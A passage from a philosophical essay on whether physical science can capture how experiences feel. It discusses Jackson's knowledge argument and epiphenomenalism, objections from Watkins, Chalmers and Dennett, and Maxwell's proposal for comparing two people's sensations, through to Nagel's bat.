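E does not appear in the second equation. If f were different, so that ripe tomatoes looked to Mary the way grass looks to other people, or if no experiences went with brain states at all, every later value of s would be the same. Mary would say "So that is red!" in the same tone of voice and write the same diary entry.

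Concluding that the look of red causes nothing because the theory has no term for it requires two further assumptions. One is that physical events are not overdetermined, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for having two sufficient causes at once. The other is that the theory does not already describe the look of red in different words. An astronomer whose theory mentions the morning star but never the evening star can still predict the motions of the planets, yet the evening star does exert gravity, because both are Venus.

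Michael Watkins (1989), in *The Knowledge Argument Against the Knowledge Argument*, aimed this reasoning at Jackson, who held that the look of red is not physical and has no physical effects. Watkins argued that if Jackson is right, people would have the same beliefs and memories about how things look even if nothing looked any way to them, and that an experience cannot justify a belief it does not cause. When Mary left her room, she would acquire beliefs about seeing red, but they would be unjustified and so would not be knowledge. Jackson's argument against physicalism requires her to gain knowledge, so he could not keep both the argument and the view he had drawn from it. Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, sets out the objection in detail.

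Two later philosophers reached the same conclusion with different arguments. Fredrik Stjernberg argued in 1999 that if Mary does learn something, the look of red must have effects, which is a reason to think it is physical. In 2003 Neil Campbell pointed to Jackson's remark that Mary will not say "ho, hum" when she sees red. He thought the story persuades people partly because they assume the new experience makes her exclaim. That may well be true of most readers, but it does not make Jackson's position contradictory, because he could say that the change in her brain makes her exclaim.

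### Jackson's idle qualities

Something is epiphenomenal if it has physical causes but no effects. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley illustrated the idea with a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which has no influence on the machinery. Jackson defended a restricted version in 1982. He claimed that certain properties of mental states, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, could make no difference to the physical world, without denying that the states themselves have physical effects. He left open whether these properties affect other mental states.

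Many people find it obvious that they pull a hand from a flame because the burn hurts. Jackson replied that one thing can regularly follow another without being its effect. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and the image of John Wayne's head then jerks in the same direction, but the projector and the film produce both images. Similarly, a brain process might produce both the hurtfulness and the movement of the hand.

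A second worry was that natural selection could hardly have favoured qualities that do nothing. Jackson replied that polar bears have heavy coats, even though the weight slows them down, because warm coats are unavoidably heavy. Experiences might likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.

He also conceded that, on his view, these qualities explain nothing and nobody understands how they fit into the scientific picture of the world. He thought this unsurprising, since people evolved to understand what they needed to survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor whose sciences work well for their surroundings. Some of their philosophers wrongly insist that those sciences can describe everything. He suggested that human physicalists might be in the same position.

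These replies show that idle qualities are possible, but they do much less to explain how a person could know that she has them. Jackson did discuss how we know about other people's experiences. If The Times reports that Spurs won, a reader can infer that The Telegraph has reported it too, although neither paper copied the other, because the match caused both reports. One could similarly infer from a person's behaviour the brain process that caused it, and from that process the experience it also caused. But Mary does not infer her own experience of red from her behaviour, and to do so she would first have to know that brain processes and experiences go together.

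### Why Jackson changed his mind

By 1996 Jackson, writing with David Braddon-Mitchell, considered Watkins's kind of objection the most powerful reply to the knowledge argument he knew. He called it the "there must be a reply" reply, because it gives reason to think the argument goes wrong somewhere without identifying where. In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he recalls a period when he believed the argument was wrong but could not say where. He had come to see his defence of idle qualities as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

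Jackson's published reasons concern how people come by their opinions. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains a person's knowledge of what red is like when she is not seeing it. He proposes a rough rule that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' causes requires. Mary's change from not knowing what red is like to knowing it has an entirely physical explanation, so what she learns should not go beyond the physical facts.

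Jackson's newspaper example no longer helped him. A reader who sees a match reported in one paper can infer that The Telegraph reported it too, but only because she knows that papers report matches. She knows this because newspapers have affected her. Qualities that cause nothing have never affected anyone, so nobody could have learned in this way that they accompany brain processes.

Jackson's reasoning relies on a bracketed sentence, "Dualist interactionism is false". Interactionists are dualists who think that experiences affect the brain. Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, objects that the knowledge argument leads to qualities with no physical effects only if one also assumes that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and he thinks nobody is obliged to assume this. His logic is correct, but interactionism implies that some ions or molecules in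 the brain move in ways that charges and fields do not explain, and nobody has found such a movement.

Jackson still had to explain why it seems so clear that Mary learns something. His answer in *Mind and Illusion* (2003) depends on what an experience represents. When a tomato looks red to someone, he argues, her experience represents the tomato as having a certain property. It can do so even if nothing has that property, just as a belief can represent the world as containing fairies when there are none. People who search the brain for the redness of an experience have mistaken what the experience represents for a property that something has.

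He also tries to explain why the property seems non-physical. A person can see at a glance that an object is round, but has to do more work to find out that it is the second largest object in the room. Colour experience gives people complicated information about how surfaces resemble and differ from one another, as quickly as they can see that something is round. It therefore seems to them that they are learning about a simple, striking quality on the surface. No physical quality fits that description, so they conclude that the quality is non-physical.

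On this account, Mary's new state differs in several ways from a mere belief that a tomato is red. It represents many features at once, without her reading or inferring anything, and it cannot represent the colour without some shape and position. It also represents the tomato as affecting her, and it plays a special part in changing her beliefs. Jackson thinks that a state with all these characteristics automatically has a feel. He ends by agreeing with Lewis that what Mary gains is a set of abilities.

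These characteristics may explain how seeing differs from believing, but they do not explain how seeing red differs from seeing grey, because Mary's experiences in the black-and-white room already had all of them. Only what is represented has changed, so Jackson needs to say what red experiences represent. In the interview he says he is undecided between thinking that colour is an illusion and thinking that red experiences represent complex similarities, such as a likeness to blood and a contrast with the sky. Mary knew all about those similarities in her room. If she would still be surprised by the tomato, Jackson has to treat her surprise as a mistake, and someone who did not already accept physicalism would have little reason to agree.

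### Does knowledge need a cause?

Jackson changed his mind because he thought that an experience must help cause our knowledge of it. Other philosophers have questioned this requirement, though it is attractive in ordinary cases. In an example that Nagasawa takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Kate believes that there is a vase in front of her. There is one, but she is looking at a laser photograph of it that stands between her and the vase. She has good reason for her true belief, yet she does not seem to know that the vase is there, apparently because the vase did not cause her belief.

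Knowledge of the future does not fit the requirement that the thing known cause the belief. On Sunday Tom tells Sally that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he does. Sally knew on Sunday that he would go, although the trip cannot have caused a belief she held the day before. Goldman therefore loosened the requirement to allow cases where a single cause, here Tom's intention, produces both the belief and the thing believed. But Mary meets this looser requirement too, since one brain process produces both the look of red and her belief about it. Nagasawa concludes that the objection to Jackson needs a version of the requirement that excludes Mary but includes Sally, and that no general theory of knowledge supplies one.

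Someone might answer that Sally has seen many people carry out their intentions, whereas Mary has never observed a brain process accompanied by the look of red. Nagasawa dismisses this difference as irrelevant because Sally's belief concerns the future and Mary's doesn't. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. A belief is not knowledge just because it shares a cause with the fact that makes it true, and Sally's past observations are a large part of why her belief is more than a lucky guess. Nagasawa has shown that the lack of a direct cause does not by itself prevent Mary from knowing, but he still has to explain what makes her belief knowledge.

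He turns to Chalmers for this. Chalmers argues that the connection between an experience and a belief about it can be closer than cause and effect. When Mary looks at the tomato and thinks that seeing red is like *this*, the experience is part of the belief, much as a sample of cloth glued to an order form is part of the order. A zombie Mary, who has no experience to include, would say the same words without having the same belief. If this is right, Watkins was wrong to say that people's beliefs would be the same whether or not they had experiences. Mary's belief does not need a causal link to the look of red, because the look of red is part of the belief.

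Chalmers adds that being acquainted with the experience gives her a reason for the belief, although other factors can defeat that reason. Nagasawa shows why this qualification matters by arguing against the stronger view that having an experience is the same as knowing about it. A baby can be in pain without knowing it because it cannot yet form such knowledge, and an adult may be too excited or distracted to form it. Someone whom an experimenter has led to expect an itch may even mistake a pain for one. Experience can therefore be at most part of the knowledge, and people can be wrong about what they feel.

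Chalmers's reply is the best available for someone who thinks the look of red does nothing, but it works only for the moment of looking. Jackson's worry about memory still applies afterwards. Suppose that Mary remembers what red is like the day after she sees the tomato. Yesterday's experience is no longer there to be part of her belief. If the look of red does nothing, the trace in her brain would be the same whatever the tomato had looked like. If she calls up an image of red, she has a new experience and must trust that it resembles the old one.

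The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty that Chalmers himself calls the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Scientists should be able to explain in physical terms why people make judgements about their experiences, including the judgement that nobody can explain experiences in physical terms. If so, the experiences seem irrelevant to explaining the judgements. A dualist who writes a book about how red looks has to accept that she would have written the same book even if nothing had ever looked red to her.

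Jackson's 1982 article hints at a way to reduce this problem. If qualities with no physical effects can still affect other mental states, the look of red might cause a non-physical belief in Mary, and she would know about that look in an ordinary, causal way. Nagasawa points out that Watkins, Stjernberg and Campbell all overlooked this possibility. But the belief would have no physical effects either, so Mary's knowledge of what red looks like would not influence what she said when someone asked her.

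### If the sensation is the brain process

Maxwell can give a simpler answer, because he identifies the sensation of red with the brain process N. N makes Mary's vocal cords move and leaves the trace in her memory, so the sensation does both. Maxwell adds that a person becomes aware of the experiential aspect of a process in her brain only if the process has the right causal and functional relations to the rest of the brain, so her knowledge of her experience depends on causes.

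The question is whether N's experiential aspect contributes to what N does. If a heavy birthday present sinks a small boat, it does so because of its weight, not because it is a present. Maxwell's complete theory predicts everything N does from its physical aspects alone. He even writes that some features, including how things look, have no causal power. On this point he is close to the Jackson of 1982, who also allowed that a mental state has physical effects and denied only that some of its properties do. Saying that the sensation is the brain process does not by itself give the look of red a causal role.

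Maxwell can reply that we can still explain Mary's gasp personalistically, by imagining how a first sight of red would astonish her. Hedda Hassel Mørch makes a related argument from 2019, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. She holds that people avoid pain because of how it feels, and that anyone who knows how pain feels can understand this in a way that no physical account provides. People could hardly manage without such explanations, but it is difficult to see how "she gasped because red astonished her" can be true if she would have gasped whatever red had looked like.

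A physicalist like Loar avoids the difficulty by identifying mental properties, as well as mental events, with physical ones. If the look of red is a physical property of N, a theory that describes what this property does is describing what the look of red does, under another name. The look helps to cause the belief, and Mary can know about it as she knows about tomatoes. This is the simplest answer to the objection, and someone who accepts the two-domain distinction can give it. But it raises the problem, familiar from phenomenal concepts, of how a person can know one property in two such different ways.

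Russellian monists hold that experience or its ingredients underlie the structure physicists describe, so they can also say that the look of red has effects. It is less clear that this lets Mary know what her experience is like. If something else had filled the same place in the structure, she would have had a different experience, or none, and used the same words. Jackson now thinks such differences would not matter. In the interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he allows that the world may have an inner nature nobody can discover, but thinks that if it changed while everything physical stayed the same, pains would hurt just as much. The monist has to deny this, and then has to explain how Mary can tell which inner nature she has encountered.

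### Is there anything more to discover?

Watkins assumed that there is something to know and asked how anyone could know it. In his 1950 article "Experience", B. A. Farrell doubted that there was anything left to know. Like Feigl, Farrell used a Martian, but in his example human beings study a Martian with unfamiliar senses. Even when they have learned everything about what he can tell apart and how he responds, they may feel that they still don't know what it is like to be him.

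Farrell argued that the investigators have nothing left to discover about the Martian's experience. If one of them says that something is missing and points to a difference the Martian can notice and react to, the science already covers it. If she means something that makes no difference to any reaction, the Martian could not pick it out either, and a raw experience with no features that anyone could pick out leaves nothing to investigate.

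This argument is powerful against someone who believes in idle qualities, because they already accept that the qualities make no difference to what anyone says. It assumes too much against other views. A physicalist who identifies the look of red with a property of N thinks the look makes a difference to many reactions. Even if a list of reactions covers every difference the Martian can report, it does not follow that someone who has the list knows what the Martian is reporting. Feigl's Martian, for example, had a complete list of the widow's words about her grief, but that does not show he knew what her grief was like.

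Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, approaches the question from the point of view of the person having the experience. He describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who are employed to keep a company's coffee tasting the same. After six years neither enjoys it any more. Chase says that the coffee tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or nerves, so the coffee no longer tastes as it used to. He says he would still love the old taste.

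The two men describe different changes, but each might be wrong. Chase's experience may have drifted too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same, or both may have changed a little. He cannot find out by concentrating on the cup in front of him, because he would have to compare it with a taste he remembers from six years ago, and his memory may have drifted too. Other people might do better by testing whether he can still identify other coffees and wines blindfold, or by examining his tongue and nerves. Dennett doubts that even a complete physiology would always show where the taste ends and the reaction to it begins. He concludes that nothing fits the traditional idea of a private quality that its owner knows directly.

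One reply is that the story is mostly about memory. Chase can be wrong about how the coffee tasted six years ago and still know how it tastes this morning. Dennett can raise the same doubt about an interval of an hour or a second, though it gets harder to take seriously as the interval shrinks. People can also be wrong about their present experiences, as when someone mistakes a pain for an itch. But a person who sometimes misreads a clock usually knows what time it is, and the two-domain distinction requires only that people sometimes know what an experience is like.

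The physiologists in the story fit the distinction. If they compared records of Chase's brain from his first week with records from today, they might find that the taste had changed when he was sure it had not. They would know more than he did about whether two of his experiences were alike, even if they had never tasted coffee, but they would not learn from the records what either taste was like.

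Chase's story is a harder problem for someone who thinks that tastes have no effects. Suppose the rule f from the discussion of Mary, which assigns an experience to each brain state, changed slowly over the years. Chase's brain, his memories and everything he says could be the same each morning while the coffee tasted different. Whenever he tried to recall the old taste, the new rule would apply to that recollection too, so it would match the coffee he was drinking. This cannot happen if the taste is a physical property of the brain process. But if the taste has no effects, Chase has to trust that the rule stays fixed, and neither he nor a physiologist could ever check.

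## Can anyone know what another person's red is like?

The rule f, which matches experiences to brain states, might drift over the years in one coffee taster, and it might also differ between two people from birth. Suppose two such people, X and Y, have ordinary eyesight and are looking at the same tomato. A complete physical theory predicts everything they will say about it, and every reading scientists will get from their brains, without a term for how red looks. Any test of whether the tomato looks the same to both of them would have to end in one of these predicted results. A critic can conclude that nobody could find out whether Y's red is like X's, even if X and Y each know their own.

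### The inverted spectrum

In 1690 John Locke considered the possibility that a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Philosophers now call this the inverted spectrum. As Dennett explains, two people will use colour words alike even if their experiences are entirely different, because adults teach children these words by pointing to things that everyone can see. Each person calls marigolds "yellow" because that is the word he learned for the way marigolds look to him.

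Some inversions would probably show up in what people say, because of the asymmetries among human hues that Hardin relied on. If Y saw blue where X sees yellow, for example, Y should find a darkened yellow patch much more like the original than X does. But judgements of similarity would not reveal the difference if Y had a set of hues that X has never seen, arranged in exactly the same pattern.

Dennett argues that even perfect technology could not compare two people's experiences. He imagines a cap on Y's head that feeds Y's visual experience into X's brain. With her eyes closed, X correctly describes everything Y is looking at, except that the sky seems yellow to her and the grass red. A technician then turns over the plug on the connecting cable, and X says that the sky is blue and the grass green. The engineers could find out which way up the plug belongs only by adjusting the machine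 until the two people's reports agreed, but reports can agree even when experiences differ.

### What words can carry

Schlick had already recommended dropping the question. In his essay *Erleben, Erkennen, Metaphysik* ("Experiencing, Knowing, Metaphysics"), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1926, he wrote that he could tell nobody what his experience of a red surface was like. Someone who had once felt pleasure, then forgotten it and lost the capacity for it, could not learn from her own notes what it had been like. He thought nobody could say whether two people's experiences of red are the same, because nobody can conceive of a method for comparing them. Whether people call the question meaningless or say it has a meaning they cannot state, he saw no point in raising it in science or philosophy. He thought the same about the question of whether other people have any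 experiences at all.

Schlick argued that people can share only a bare pattern of relations, as in abstract geometry, where "between" stands for any relation that satisfies the axioms. X can observe that Y always calls the same things red, but the sameness Y sees between two tomatoes may still differ from the sameness X sees. Noticing that two things are the same is itself an experience, and its quality might vary from person to person. Schlick concluded that physicists leave out no more than poets do. The word "green" in a poem expresses only a relation that connects the things people call green, and a physicist who gives the frequency of the light expresses more. The poet also tries to make the reader experience something, but Schlick did not count that as telling the reader anything.

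Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known illustration of the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and they all say they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain quite different things, or things that keep changing. If people can still use the word "beetle" with one another, Wittgenstein argues, it does not work as the name of the thing in the box. The thing "cancels out, whatever it is", since the box might even be empty.

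The story is about what a shared word means, and Maxwell can largely agree with it, since he allows that X and Y may communicate only how they sort things as red. He adds that even if Y could not be mistaken when he says "I am having the sensation of red", X would need an elaborate comparison of their brain processes to be certain what Y meant. Wittgenstein said that a sensation was "not a something, but not a nothing either". Dennett goes further and denies that the word "qualia" refers to any properties at all.

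Neither Schlick's argument nor Wittgenstein's beetle in a box shows that nobody can compare two people's experiences of red. Someone who can smell two things can tell that they smell alike without being able to describe either smell. Wittgenstein stipulates that nobody can look into another person's box. But if a sensation is a brain process, other people can examine it, and may even be able to produce a similar one in themselves.

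### Maxwell's third person

In 1968 Maxwell tried to describe the method of comparison that Schlick thought inconceivable. X cannot become Y, but a person's brain could in principle come to resemble Y's in every physical respect that matters, and Maxwell thinks that is enough. He proposes that X's and Y's sensations are alike if a third person, Z, would judge them alike after having both. The comparison has three conditions:

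1. Process A is occurring in X's brain, and process B is occurring in Y's.
2. X has this kind of sensation when, and only when, A occurs in her brain. The same is true of Y and B.
3. A and B occur one after the other in Z's brain.

Z does not have to copy either brain exactly. Scientists can find out how far X's brain state can vary before X notices a difference, and any state within that range counts as A.

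On this account an inverted spectrum is possible, and people could discover one. X and Y might sort every object in the same way, yet when they look at the same object, process A might occur in X's brain and process B in Y's, where Z would see red if A occurred in Z's own brain and green if B did. Maxwell thinks this is a great advantage over the only alternative he can find, which defines two people's sensations as similar if they can tell the same things apart. That definition makes an inverted spectrum impossible, although most people would say it makes sense to wonder about one.

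Maxwell's method also gives an answer to Dennett's puzzle about the plug, at least when the two brains work in the same way. The plug is the right way up when it produces in X the kind of process occurring in Y. Physiologists could check this with instruments, without asking either person what colour the sky looks.

Nobody has made such a comparison, but the achromatopsia patients who could compare a treated eye with an untreated one came slightly closer to doing so.

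### Does the same process bring the same sensation?

The method works only if every Z gives the same verdict. Maxwell therefore assumes that if A and B feel alike to one person, they feel alike to anyone in whose brain they occur. He calls this an empirical hypothesis, because a scientist could produce A and then B in Y's brain and test whether Y can tell them apart.

Such experiments test less than the method needs. Let f_X and f_Y give the sensations that go with brain processes in X and in Y, and let d measure how different two sensations seem. The experiments could establish that

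d(f_X(A), f_X(B)) = d(f_Y(A), f_Y(B))

for every pair of processes A and B. This can hold even if A feels one way to X and another way to Y. Two pianos tuned a semitone apart have the same intervals between their keys, although no key sounds the same note on both. A sceptic who thinks that one process might look red to X and green to Y will say that Z finds out only how it looks to Z.

To answer the sceptic, Maxwell needs the principle that the same kind of process comes with the same sensation in every brain. Philosophers who disagree about the mind can accept this principle for different reasons. A physicalist such as Loar thinks the sensation is the process, so two people with the same process must have the same sensation. A property dualist can say that laws of nature connect the two, and that these laws are the same in every brain. A chemist relies on a similar principle when she melts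 one pure sample of gold and expects all the others to melt at the same temperature.

A sceptic can reject the principle without contradicting any observation, but he then has to suppose that two brains alike in every measurable way differ in this one way for no reason. He would have as much reason to doubt that his red today is like his red yesterday. Maxwell admits that his test may not capture everything people hope to mean when they ask whether two people have the same sensation. He blames this on a habit of thinking of sensations as entirely separate from anything in the brain.

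### Can Z rely on memory?

Z has to compare the second sensation with a memory of the first. Maxwell assumes without argument that people can generally do this, and Dennett challenges the assumption with a story. A man wakes up to find that the grass seems to have turned red and the sky yellow, and learns that a surgeon has tampered with his brain. The surgeon may have swapped signals near the start of the visual pathway, which changed the man's experiences. Or the surgeon may have left those signals alone and altered the links to memory, so that grass looks as it always did but the man misremembers how it used to look. He would be equally startled either way and could not tell which had happened by looking at the grass. Dennett concludes that memory raises the same problem as the cable between two people, so making the comparison within one person does not help.

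A simple control would catch many errors of memory. Before Z compares A with B, the experimenter could produce A twice. If Z's memory changed the look of A, the second A would not match the remembered first one, and Z would report a difference between two identical processes. If Z passed this test with many processes, the experimenter would have good evidence that Z's memory was reliable over the few seconds the comparison takes. The principle that the same process brings the same sensation rules out the possibility that Z's sensations and memories change together and so always match.

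The surgeon's two operations also leave different marks on the brain, so a neuroscientist could find out which one the man had undergone and learn something about his experience that he could not learn by himself. Dennett's story shows that Z's own report is not enough, but Maxwell's method already requires scientists to examine Z's brain.

### How alike must two processes be?

No two brains are exactly the same, so Maxwell has to say when a process in Z counts as similar enough to one in X. In his 2011 paper Maxwell lists six standards:

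| Standard | What the two processes must share |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every physical detail |
| 2 | The same pattern of firing in the same kind of neurons |
| 3 | The same pattern of firing and connections, even if one brain uses microchips |
| 4 | The same pattern of signals, even if the two brains code the strength of a signal differently |
| 5 | The same role in controlling what the person does |
| 6 | Only the behaviour that results |

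He rejects the first two as too strict, since by those standards a person would probably never have the same experience twice. He rejects the last because it is barely distinguishable from behaviourism. He chooses the fifth without arguing for it, and says it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence to decide between the third, fourth and fifth.

This choice raises the problem of the plug again. Suppose that certain cells in X's brain fire fast for red and slowly for green, that the same cells in Y's brain do the reverse, and that the rest of each brain is adapted to its own code. By the third standard, a tomato produces different processes in X and Y. Scientists would reproduce each process unchanged in Z, whose brain uses X's code, and Z would see red and then green. By the fifth standard, Y's slow firing has the same role as X's fast firing, so the scientists should translate Y's code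 into Z's first. Z would then see red both times. Translating the code is equivalent to turning over the plug, and no instrument can show whether the scientists should do it.

Maxwell's method can therefore compare X's red with Y's only after someone has decided which physical similarities matter. The decision may make little difference for most pairs of people, because human brains develop in broadly similar ways. It would matter a great deal when asking whether a robot with a brain of microchips sees red as people do.

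### Inferring what someone else sees

Given a standard of similarity, and the principle that similar processes bring similar sensations, a person can combine what she knows from physics with what she knows from seeing. Suppose Mary has left her room and wants to know how a tomato looks to a colleague. She can reason as follows:

1. When I looked at a tomato, it looked like *this*.
2. Process N was occurring in my brain at the time.
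3. N is now occurring in my colleague's brain.
4. The same kind of process brings the same kind of experience in any human brain.
5. My colleague is therefore having an experience like *this*.

Mary could not have learned the first premise from her books, or the second or third by looking at tomatoes. A physicist blind from birth could accept steps 2 to 4 and conclude that the two experiences were alike without knowing what either was like. A sighted person who knew no physics could only guess at the conclusion from her colleague's behaviour.

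On Maxwell's view, the physical theory needs one non-physical addition here, the link between N and the look of red. Jackson came to think it needs none, because enough physical information about the world would in principle let someone deduce "the redness of our reds". If he is right, Mary could have reached her conclusion about her colleague without looking at a tomato.

People can use the same combination to know what an experience will be like before they have it. A woman who has seen the yellow light in the colour-match example can work out how the matching mixture of red and green lights will look to her before anyone switches it on. She knows from the physics that the two will look alike, and she remembers how the yellow light looked.

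### Understanding people by imagining

People rarely examine each other's brains, and usually rely on the personalistic, or empathic, understanding that Maxwell contrasts with physical explanation. In Maxwell's 2000 account, a person uses herself as a model of someone else. She imagines having the other person's circumstances, beliefs, values and aims, and then tries to understand this imagined self as she would ordinarily understand herself. In 2011 Maxwell added that imagining an action produces brain processes similar to those that would occur if one were really doing it. On this view, someone who imagines another person's experience is a rough version of Z.

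This kind of explanation works in the opposite direction from physics. A physicist explains something familiar, such as the warmth of tea, by something unfamiliar, such as the motion of molecules. A biographer explains conduct that seems strange by showing that it grew out of hopes and fears the reader already knows. Maxwell points out that scientists need this understanding too, because to follow a colleague's ideas they have to see the problem from the colleague's point of view.

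Schlick knew this way of understanding people and denied that it was knowledge. He described a historian who feels he has understood an event once he has relived what he believes the participants went through. Schlick thought enriching experience was the highest task there is, but that it had nothing to do with knowing. Yet the historian also forms a belief about the participants, and that belief could be false. Dennett, who is faintly nauseated by the smell of cauliflower, describes watching someone eat it eagerly and supposing that it must taste different to that person. He might be wrong, because the other person might taste the same thing and like it. Dennett thinks the mistake is to assume that there is a taste to compare once we set aside how each person reacts to it. If there is one, his guess is true or false, and a true guess backed by good evidence looks very much like knowledge.

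A person can imagine only what her brain is able to produce, so sympathy will not show someone blind from birth what red looks like. A sighted person who tries to imagine her friend's red will imagine her own, whether or not the two are alike, and needs the evidence about brains to find out if she is right.

### Is there only one way to match sensations with brain processes?

In 2000 Maxwell thought that nothing could explain why N brings the look of red rather than green, but he soon changed his mind and proposed his single mapping as an explanation. In 2011 he illustrated it by asking the reader to imagine a godlike being whose brain can have every possible sensation. This being could pass from sights to sounds as smoothly as a rising tone changes pitch, through sensations that no human has had. Brain processes, described by their roles in controlling behaviour, would form a space of the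 same shape as the space of sensations. If the two spaces fitted together in only one way, N would have to go with red.

A small example shows what the proposal requires. Suppose there are three brain processes, P, Q and R, where P and Q differ by 3, Q and R by 4, and P and R by 5. Three sensations differ from one another by the same amounts. There is only one way to match the processes to the sensations, since the two processes that differ by 3 must go with the two sensations that differ by 3, and so on. But if P and Q also differed by 4, and the sensations changed in the same way, P and R could swap places without changing any of the differences. There would then be two ways to match them, and the differences would not explain which is correct.

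David Chalmers raised this difficulty with Maxwell by email. He argued that human sensations seem to have such symmetries, because someone could have an inverted spectrum and still tell all the same colours apart. Maxwell replied that the space of all possible sensations need not share the symmetries of the human part of it. In the example, one could add a fourth process that differs by 3 from P, by 5 from Q and by 6 from R, with a fourth sensation to match. P and R could then no longer be swapped, because they differ from the fourth process by different amounts. Maxwell may also have conceded too much about colour, because if Hardin is right that the human hues are asymmetrical, they cannot be swapped even when considered on their own.

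Maxwell also gives an evolutionary reason why human sensations might occupy scattered patches of a much larger space. An animal that confused seeing with hearing would not live long, so natural selection would have favoured senses that feel as different as possible.

Maxwell admits that the idea doesn't explain why sensations exist, or why the godlike being has the sensations it does and not a different set with the same structure. The idea also doesn't help us compare X's red with Y's. Maxwell assumes that conscious brains which work in similar enough ways have the same sensations, and the unique matching is meant to explain only why they all have these particular ones. He sees little prospect of testing the idea directly, because exploring new sensations would require surgery that he considers thoroughly objectionable. The best hope is that scientists will develop a successful theory of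 how human brains control behaviour, and that this theory will predict the shape of the larger space.

### Fred's extra colour

Jackson imagines a man, Fred, who has a colour experience that no other human shares. To Fred, the two colours he sees in ripe tomatoes look as different as yellow and blue. He has often tried to teach his friends the difference and has concluded that everyone else is colour-blind. Jackson compares him to the sighted man in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who never convinces the inhabitants that he has a sense they lack.

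Other people cannot imagine Fred's experience by extending their own. According to Thompson's *Novel colours*, a new hue would resemble red, green, yellow and blue in being a hue, but would not be at all reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish. The simple model that gives each colour three numbers would need a fourth number for it, so ordinary people could not get it by mixing the colours they know, just as Mary could not get red by mixing greys.

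Maxwell's method can still work for Fred, and Jackson's own story contains a version of it. Fred leaves his body to science, and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. People would be excited to find out at last what the extra colour was like. Jackson took their excitement to show that all the physical information about Fred had left something out, but it also suggests that they could find out what was missing. The recipient would remember how tomatoes used to look to her, so she could say whether either of Fred's two colours looked like ordinary red, which Fred never knew.

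The obstacles are mostly practical. The recipient's brain might fail to use the new signals, as the brains of some gene-therapy patients seem to have done. But adult squirrel monkeys were able to use a new type of cone, and Fred is human, so his brain is probably not very different from other people's. The recipient also doesn't have to become Fred. Jackson stresses that his complaint was that we don't know one property of Fred's experience, not that we don't know what it is like to *be* Fred, which nobody else could know.

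### Nagel's bat

A bat is a much harder case for Maxwell. His method requires that X's and Y's brain processes could both occur in one brain, Z's. In 1968 Maxwell assumed that any two human brains were similar enough for this, and expected difficulties only with robots and Martians. If X's brain could not produce Y's processes, surgeons might rebuild it until it could. X might not survive the operation as the same person, but Maxwell thought it would be enough if someone came out of it able to make the comparison.

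There may be no one who could know both what a bat's sonar is like and what human seeing and hearing are like. Maxwell notes in his 2011 paper that what a process in one part of a brain feels like may depend on how the rest of the brain is organised. If surgeons added a bat's sonar process to a human brain, it might not feel as it does to the bat. If they changed the rest of the brain to suit the process, the resulting creature might perceive as a bat does but no longer remember what human seeing and hearing were like.

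Maxwell considers the possibility that each kind of brain has its own separate island of sensations, and accepts that comparing sensations from different islands would then be meaningless. He would have to say this about people and bats, as Schlick said it about any two people, and that is hard to believe. If there is something it is like to perceive by sonar, it ought to be more like hearing, more like seeing, or not much like either, even if no brain could do all three. But anyone who makes this objection has to give up Maxwell's account of what the comparison means, and has no other method to offer. To avoid the problem, Maxwell suggests that the islands might overlap. If a bat shared some sensations with another animal, and that animal shared some with us, a chain of comparisons could connect the bat's sensations with ours.

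Nagel's critics think he exaggerated the difficulty. Dennett believes that outside observers could discover the most important features of a bat's consciousness. They could certainly find out which echoes a bat can tell apart and which it treats as similar, and use this to map its sensations as human colours have been mapped. Maxwell agrees that a theory of how a brain controls behaviour could provide such a map for sensations no human has had, but says that it would not tell us what they were like. Nagel ended his 1974 essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand. He expected it to capture some of the structure of perception but leave something out.
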